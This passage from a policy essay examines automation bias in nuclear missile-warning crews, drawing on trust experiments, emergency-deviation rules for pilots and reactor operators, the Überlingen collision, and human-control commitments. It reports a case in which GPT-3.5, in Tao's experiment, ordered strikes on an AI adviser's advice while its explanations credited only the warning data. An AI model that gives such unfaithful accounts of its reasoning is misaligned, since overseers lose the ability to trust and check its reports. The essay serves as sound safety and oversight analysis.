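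The shootdowns are therefore good evidence that an army can train people into automation bias. Because these crews were not left to decide freely, their behavior reveals little about how far an average operator would trust a machine if given that freedom. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's later conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The equivalent mistake in early warning would be to field an aid that its developers know misreads low sunlight on clouds, without telling the crews.

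### Aids that are nearly always right, and alarms that are nearly always wrong

Making an aid more accurate does not cure overreliance and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The total number of mistakes could still fall, since an excellent aid gives people less wrong advice to follow, but people are least prepared to catch the mistakes that remain.

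Writing in Breaking Defense (2025), Paul Scharre expects AI to fail in a nuclear crisis because the situation would lie outside its training data. He worries that by then a good peacetime record would have lulled operators into trusting it too much. Even if an aid had correctly classified thousands of forest fires and test launches, that would be little evidence of how it would handle an attack.

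People can also rely too much on an aid by failing to act when it doesn't prompt them. In the talk *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) describes safety reviewers who take the lack of a prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong, when it may only reflect a gap in the training data. A warning crew would make this mistake if it stopped looking at tracks that the aid had not marked. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct themselves.

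Frequent false alarms make people trust machine advice too little. According to Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so the person and the alarm together detect problems less well than the alarm would alone. They test whether people weigh their trust in the alarm against confidence in their own ability, and work by hand when that confidence is higher.

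Daily experience in a missile warning centre would encourage operators to ignore alarms. With 1,200 false alarms for every real event, an operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. Even if software removed 80% of the false alarms, that operator would still be right 99.6% of the time. Cutting false alarms saves work, but on these figures operators would still learn from experience that any given alarm is almost certainly false.

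The same crew could easily trust an aid too little at some times and too much at others. The crew might click through routine alerts with little attention, then defer completely to a rare one marked "highest" reliability from a system that had never issued such a warning. The aid therefore has to show fewer alerts for routine tracks and occasionally check that the crew has looked at them. It also has to make the crew consult the sensors before accepting its verdict on a serious alarm.

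Fatigue complicates the question of trust, and several of the famous American alarms came in the middle of the night. A 2025 experiment on spotting undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, found that people relied on an automatic aid roughly as much as it deserved, and that this did not change when they were tired. But they did get worse at judging their own answers, because they became more confident in false alarms. A tired crew may therefore use the aid sensibly and still make a mistaken report with too much confidence.

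### Judging before seeing the advice

The console described earlier has operators record their own judgement before they see the aid's assessment. Stein gives a further reason for this order, arguing that reviewers who routinely see the AI's output first gradually come to review differently, and that the change is hard for them to notice. He presents this as an argument, not an experimental result.

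The available experiments show that people can trust machine advice too much even when they make their own judgment first. In a simulation of drone strikes described in UC Merced's *Study*, people made a choice, heard a robot's randomly generated opinion and then chose again. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on first choices to about 50% on final choices. When the robot agreed with them, people almost always kept their choice and felt significantly more confident in it. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and had urged them to treat the task as real.

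Participants at West Point also answered before hearing the advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. Neither experiment included people who saw the advice first, so answering first may still have improved the results.

An operator who judges an alarm before seeing the machine's advice leaves a record of that first judgement, even if doing so doesn't improve the final one. In the drone simulation, the first answers were more accurate than the final ones. If a warning centre reported both judgements instead of only the final one, superiors could see that the operator had doubted the alarm until seeing the machine's advice.

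### Stated confidence and explanations

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", against 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The description also made little difference to the young civilians, who changed 11.7% of their answers with the first description and 11.4% with the second. These percentages are doubtful because the same paper elsewhere gives overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, without explaining why. The difference between the two descriptions is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

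Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was sensible given what the cadets had heard. But the description was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, where both kinds of adviser were wrong about half the time. Telling a crew that an aid has passed extensive tests will increase their reliance on it even if the tests did not cover the alarm in front of them.

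In the nine-country study, the description of the adviser's testing mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average. Those who trusted it less relied on their general opinion of the technology. Test results may therefore do little to persuade a sceptical officer, while making a trusting one trust the adviser more. Both studies described the testing in general terms and did not show the adviser's confidence in each case, so we can't tell from them how crews would respond to a calibrated score like the one discussed earlier.

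DIU has asked for explanations in its planned software, but explanations can increase misplaced trust as well as guard against it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It also found that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. "Motion consistent with a missile" is a simplistic explanation, and a list of 40 weighted features is a mentally taxing one. An explanation would be more useful if it named the satellite that detected the heat and the minute by which a particular radar should see the object, because a crew can check both.

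An explanation may also leave out the real reason for a decision. In Tao's experiment, GPT-3.5 ordered no strikes when given the warning indicators without advice, but ordered nine on the reliable AI's advice when given the same indicators. For five of those nine, its explanation described the warning data themselves as high-risk and never mentioned the advice. An operator reading those explanations would have thought the model had ordered the strikes because of the indicators.

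### Training with failures

Crews can learn to check an aid by seeing it fail. Tao's experiment supports this, and the Defense Science Board had reached a similar view from Patriot's use in the field. Hawley quotes the board's recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". He adds that crews who master a set of drills come to believe they are ready for combat, when the drills may limit how they respond.

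Surprises in a warning crew's exercises would have to include both false alarms and missed attacks. If the aid gives a false alarm in every exercise, crews will learn to discount its alarms and may dismiss a true one. Some exercises should therefore have the aid dismiss a real attack, and others should have it be right when the operator has a tempting reason to doubt it.

It is harder to decide how often the aid should fail in exercises. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people stay more alert when an aid's accuracy varies. But if the aid fails in every third exercise, crews will underestimate its accuracy on duty, and if it fails as rarely as the real one, a given crew may never see it fail. Trainers could make failures common and tell crews the true rate, though crews may not believe that number over their own experience.

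General education about AI is a less certain remedy. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers, more so than people with none. A one-day course might leave officers with about that moderate level of knowledge. Expertise in the job is not complete protection either. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

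### From short tasks to a warning crew

None of these experiments resembles a career in a warning centre. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey for a bonus of 0.1% of their course points. NORAD held six threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983, so an officer could have worked shifts for several years without taking part in one.

Tao gives reasons to expect either less or more automation bias in a real crisis. People might try harder when millions of lives depend on the decision, and senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and time pressure impair judgement, a real aid would process far more data than anyone could read, and crews might have years of good experience with it instead of four crises.

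The last reason seems the most important. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong half the time, and no military would field an aid like that. A real aid would be right so often that operators would rarely practise disagreeing with it, which on Lyell and Coiera's evidence makes overreliance worse. A warning crew could therefore exceed the West Point rate of one error in 12, even though it would be better trained for its task.

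Experiments on individuals also miss how people influence each other. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop noted that confident speakers often shaped decisions more than the data did. An operator who would give an aid's advice little weight when alone might give it much more after a confident colonel repeats it on a conference call.

Studies of more senior officers measure attitudes rather than behavior. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers may not predict what they would do with four minutes left.

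The experiments are more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting error rates. They give some reason to show crews the aid's failures in training, and to avoid presenting a general test record as evidence about a particular alarm. A warning centre would have to study its own crews to learn their actual error rates. On routine tracks, it could record each operator's first judgement, the aid's assessment and the final report, then compare all three with what the track turned out to be. With thousands of potential events a month, the centre would soon know how often its crews make errors by following the aid on ordinary false alarms.

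Real launches are much rarer, and nuclear attacks have to be simulated. Crews would behave most naturally if tests were unannounced, but after the alarm of November 1979, nobody should run such a test on equipment connected to the live system.

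## Where rules already let operators depart from procedure

A warning centre that knew how often its crews made errors by following an aid would still have to tell them when they could act on their own doubts. Supporters of strict procedure fear that any written exception will make the rules ineffective, since an officer under pressure can always decide that it applies. Aviation and nuclear regulators have faced the same concern for decades. They let pilots and reactor operators break rules in an emergency, and they tell pilots to disobey an air traffic controller whose instructions contradict the aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

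| | Pilot's emergency authority (US) | Reactor emergencies (US) | Collision avoidance (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may depart | The pilot in command | The company that runs the reactor | The pilots |
| From what | Flight rules | Licence conditions and technical specifications | The controller's instructions |
| Trigger | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | An emergency in which no permitted action is clearly good enough | An instruction from the system, such as to climb or descend |
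| Approval beforehand | None | A licensed senior operator, or someone more senior | None |
| Report | Written, if the regulator asks | Immediate notice to the regulator | Word to the controller as soon as possible |

### Pilots and reactor operators

The pilot's rule is the broadest. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), makes the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it. In an emergency, the pilot "may deviate from any rule of this part to the extent required" to meet the emergency, and must send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

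The rule does not define an emergency. Its main limit is the phrase "to the extent required", so a pilot with an engine fire can turn for the nearest airport without clearance but can't use the fire to excuse an unrelated violation. Pilots also have a strong reason not to abuse the rule, because they are on board.

The reactor rule is more cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and each licence includes technical specifications that set operating limits and required actions. NRC (1982) explained that it was proposing the rule because its regulations did not then permit departures under any conditions, and operators were understandably reluctant to act against their licences.

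The NRC's example came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators needed to keep nitrogen out of the core by shutting off the accumulators, which are tanks of water under nitrogen pressure that empty into the reactor when its pressure falls. The specifications prohibited this while the reactor was still at substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the need. The NRC also pointed to simpler conflicts. Several failures at once could make two procedures contradict each other, or a routine test could come due during an emergency and take needed equipment out of use.

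The current eCFR text allows a departure only if it is reasonable, it is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and no permitted action that would give adequate protection is "immediately apparent". The last condition does the most to keep operators within procedure, because they have to consider the permitted actions first. The NRC said in 1982 that the rule was not for cases where there was time to amend the licence or where existing procedures applied.

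A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. After Three Mile Island, a review group recommended getting the agreement of the most senior company and NRC staff available. The NRC declined to involve its own staff in the decision because that would shift responsibility for safety to the regulator, and because its staff on site might not be qualified to judge. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to decide because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on both the basis and the importance of the specifications.

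The NRC later gave more weight to rank. It explained in a draft notice, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who can approve a departure. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, even if they hold no operator's licence. An industry template had also required the official in charge of the emergency to get a senior operator's approval, and the NRC let plants keep or drop that step. A warning centre should probably keep it, because a general may have the authority to hold back an alert without knowing what a particular sensor check is for.

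It is harder to show that the rule has left ordinary procedure intact. The NRC expected operators to use the exception rarely, and promised to review each use carefully and punish only unreasonable actions. It also admitted that its proposal gave operators little guidance on which situations qualified. But the exception is still in force more than 40 years later, and eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* shows that the NRC has carried it into its newer licensing rules. The NRC would be unlikely to have done so if it thought plants were abusing the exception, though a count of how often they had used it would be better evidence.

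### Überlingen and the rule to follow the machine

The rule for collision avoidance took its present form largely because of an accident over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zürich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and the collision alert on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

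The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. These systems exchange signals about once a second, estimate when the aircraft will be closest, and coordinate their instructions so that one climbs while the other descends.

The Boeing's crew followed their system's instructions. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the systems' first instructions, about 1,100 feet below their original height. All 71 people on board died, most of them children.

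The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed their collision-avoidance systems, because the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. They would probably also have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller. He had given the Boeing no new instruction, so it would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed below. German investigators found that the rules and manuals of the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and the system as an additional one.

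In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight standards, decided that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system's instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the system's instruction. Once pilots report that they are following it, the controller stops directing their flight path until the conflict between the aircraft is over. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instruction when the other aircraft does not manoeuvre as it should.

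Aircraft collision avoidance is a poor precedent for putting a nuclear warning aid above an officer. The collision-avoidance system measures the positions of aircraft that answer its signals and gives one of a few simple instructions. Developers can test it on a huge number of ordinary encounters, and near misses can reveal its failures before anyone dies. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed the collision-avoidance system. Missiles do not answer a nuclear warning aid's signals, and its developers have no record of real attacks to test it on.

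The accident does show the danger of waiting until an alarm to decide who prevails. Suppose Strategic Command kept its bombers on the ground because NORAD's crew doubted a warning, while the Pentagon sent up command aircraft because the aid gave it a high confidence rating. Each would be following a sensible rule, but Russian officers watching the aircraft could not know that.

### What a warning centre could borrow

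The reactor rule allows a departure only when no adequate permitted action is immediately apparent. During the alarm off Oregon in October 1979, a similar rule would have required the duty officer to hold the conference he skipped, because he could have used it to tell its members that no second radar had confirmed the track. If the BBC is right that protocol bound the duty officer to the computer's readouts in Petrov's case, Petrov had no permitted way to report that the alarm looked false, and the rule would have allowed him to break protocol.

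The reactor rule's purpose, protecting the public, gives a warning officer less guidance because it does not show which way to err. Reactor operators usually know what a safer state looks like. The newer licensing rules let a plant adjust its output to demand from the grid only if an automatic system or a licensed operator can refuse demands that might threaten safe operation. Refusing such a demand means losing some electricity, but a country that dismisses a true warning could lose its bombers. A rule that lets early-warning officers depart from procedure therefore has to name the acts it covers, such as reporting doubt or asking superiors to hold an alert step. The 1980 system-confidence rule did something similar for raising readiness.

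Reactor rules also require plants to have written procedures for responding to a report that an aircraft may be about to attack them. According to eCFR, these procedures must cover checking that the report is authentic and staying in continuous contact with its source, so staff can question the report without departing from procedure.

The biggest obstacle to copying either rule in early warning is the lack of useful feedback. After a pilot or a reactor operator breaks a rule, investigators can often work out whether breaking it was necessary. Because almost every alarm at a warning centre is false, a review based on results would approve nearly every doubt, including careless ones. The NRC's standard fits early warning better, because it depends on whether the action was reasonable in the circumstances. If two officers correctly doubted an alarm, a reviewer applying that standard would approve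 the one who did so because a working satellite showed nothing, but not the one who did so because alarms are always false.

An alert also affects people outside the procedure. When a pilot leaves an assigned height, nearby crews follow the same rules and can hear from the same controllers, but an adversary who sees bombers taking off has no such guidance. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow, which has no expiry date, partly addresses this problem. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. Governments, not crews, have this duty, but a crew's recorded doubt could prompt the notification.

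### What governments have promised about AI

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that concern about an AI system reporting a non-existent attack helped prompt the United States, France, Britain and China to promise human control over the final decision to launch. The promises cover the launch decision, although the error would occur earlier, at the warning stage.

The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, shows that their wording varies.

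| Commitment | What humans are to control or do | Does it reach warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, read literally |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | Positive actions in carrying out the president's decisions | No |
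| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Weapons systems, with humans bearing ultimate responsibility | Not expressly |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| Russian report, 2026 | A "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Possibly |
| US report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, read literally |

The American promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president's decision ought to cover the warning centre, because a missile warning informs that decision. But the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the fact sheet quotes, concerns weapons that need a human operator to select targets and authorise an attack on them. It does not define what a human must do when assessing a warning. An officer who had to forward every alert from an aid, with no way to object, could still count as a human in the loop.

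Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower understanding. They agreed only that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, though they also discussed treating the risks of military AI more carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, describes the wider consensus behind this understanding as encouraging but non-binding. Shanahan thinks the consensus distracts from the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

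Section 1638 has the force of law, but it is a statement of policy. It states that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out the president's decisions. Because this principle applies after the president has decided, an officer could not rely on it to dispute an aid's warning.

Other promises have weakened or stayed vague. A draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI contained the "informing and executing" language, but Shanahan points out that the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that the declaration still stands but seems to get little attention. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. It has a point about the definitions. According to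 the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, governments have not agreed on any definitions for AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put human control into practice.

Letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons is the easiest case to rule out, but Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have not formally renounced it. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed document. The centre is still fairly hopeful about smaller agreements on AI. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay useful for years, and that governments could refer to testing standards that are already partly public.

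The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) describes a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 in which President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. The update would stop an aid from overriding a commander, but a junior officer who disagrees with both needs a different protection.

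### Fail-safe reviews and operational safeguards

Several proposals from 2026 apply more closely to the warning operator. Isabelle Williams, in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, calls for every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic reviews of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central, and that engineers could test the technology adequately, but that AI may undermine all three assumptions.

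She also doubts that a human in the loop means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have no time to work without them. A fail-safe review could examine this in a warning centre by asking for the last 20 serious alarms on which an officer and an aid disagreed, and finding out what happened to each objection. But the definition of a fail-safe review is about preventing the use of weapons, so reviewers would have to choose to include disagreements in warning centres.

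The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists and sets out five policy options. It recommends testing AI for false alarms and "drift" (a change in a model's performance over time), and testing the people and the software together in realistic conditions. It also recommends clear lines of accountability that auditors can check, and barriers that stop a support tool from gradually taking on decisions without a new review. Such a barrier would matter if an aid that was introduced to sort tracks later began removing them from the crew's screen.

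None of the five options gives a warning officer a right to object, but the report recommends avoiding designs that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis, and it treats preserving the option of restraint as a goal in itself. One panellist argued that delay can help calm a crisis because diplomacy and other human channels move slowly. This argument is easier to accept for a leader weighing retaliation than for a crew with a submarine-launched missile on its screen.

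The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn human launch authority into operational safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* similarly argues for putting into practice a declaration by religious leaders, policymakers and experts. That declaration builds on a 2025 call by Nobel laureates to preserve decision time in a nuclear crisis. Shanahan suggests a more specific step, requiring analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without disclosure, decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading, and so can hardly doubt its contribution.

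### Protecting the officer who objects

Permission to doubt an alarm does little good if operators can lose their careers for using it. In civil aviation, pilots and controllers can report safety problems to NASA, and the FAA may not use those reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Federal rules also forbid reactor companies from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. American military law protects service members who report lawbreaking or specific dangers to public safety, but an operator's judgement about a live alarm may not count as such a report.

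A warning centre could adapt the aviation model by barring commanders from using an officer's honest judgement about an alarm in disciplinary action or a performance review. The protection would need a limit, since an officer who invents data or refuses to look at the sensors should not keep the job. The NRC's test of reasonableness is a fair way to set that limit. According to the NRC, when the commissioners approved the 1982 proposal, Thomas Roberts asked that the circumstances in which operators had acted be carefully considered in any enforcement.

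The same protection should cover officers who believed a false alarm. If only doubters were safe, crews would learn to doubt.

Drills are the only place where an officer who doubts warnings too readily would be found out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer wrongly disputes one true attack in ten. In ten simulated attacks a year, the chance of at least one such mistake is 65%. For an officer who wrongly disputes one in 50, the chance would be only 18% in one year and 64% over five years. Drills with a faulty aid should therefore carry the crew's objection up the chain of command, with real senior officers deciding whether to accept it. Otherwise they would test whether the crew objects but not how the command responds.

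Reactor rules show how to keep such drills from becoming a formality. People with no direct responsibility for running a plant's emergency programme must review it every year. They can review it less often if the programme's performance justifies that, but they must cover every part at least once every two years. According to eCFR, they must also review it within a year of any change in staff, procedures or equipment that could weaken it. They evaluate the drills and report to senior management, and the company keeps the results for five years. If the NRC finds preparedness inadequate and the plant does not fix it within four months, the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down.

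After an update to an AI aid, the reviewers should test the new version with crews before it goes into service rather than wait a year, since retraining could suddenly change its errors. The threat of a shutdown has no direct equivalent, because a country will not switch off its early warning. The country could switch off the aid and return crews to the sensor displays until the faults were fixed, but only if crews still practise without the aid.

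Good records would make all this possible, and the system should create them automatically. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook, which is a good reason not to make officers keep the records during an alarm. The log should include the officer's judgement, the aid's output and version, the sensor data and the response from superiors. It should also include what the crew could see at each moment, because reviewers who know how an alarm ended will find it hard to imagine how the screen looked to people who didn't.

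Crews might speak less freely if they thought commanders would search the log for mistakes. Pilots had the same worry about cockpit voice recorders, and the FAA does not use those recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. Alarm logs need a similar limit. They also need reviewers from outside the warning centre who are cleared to read them.
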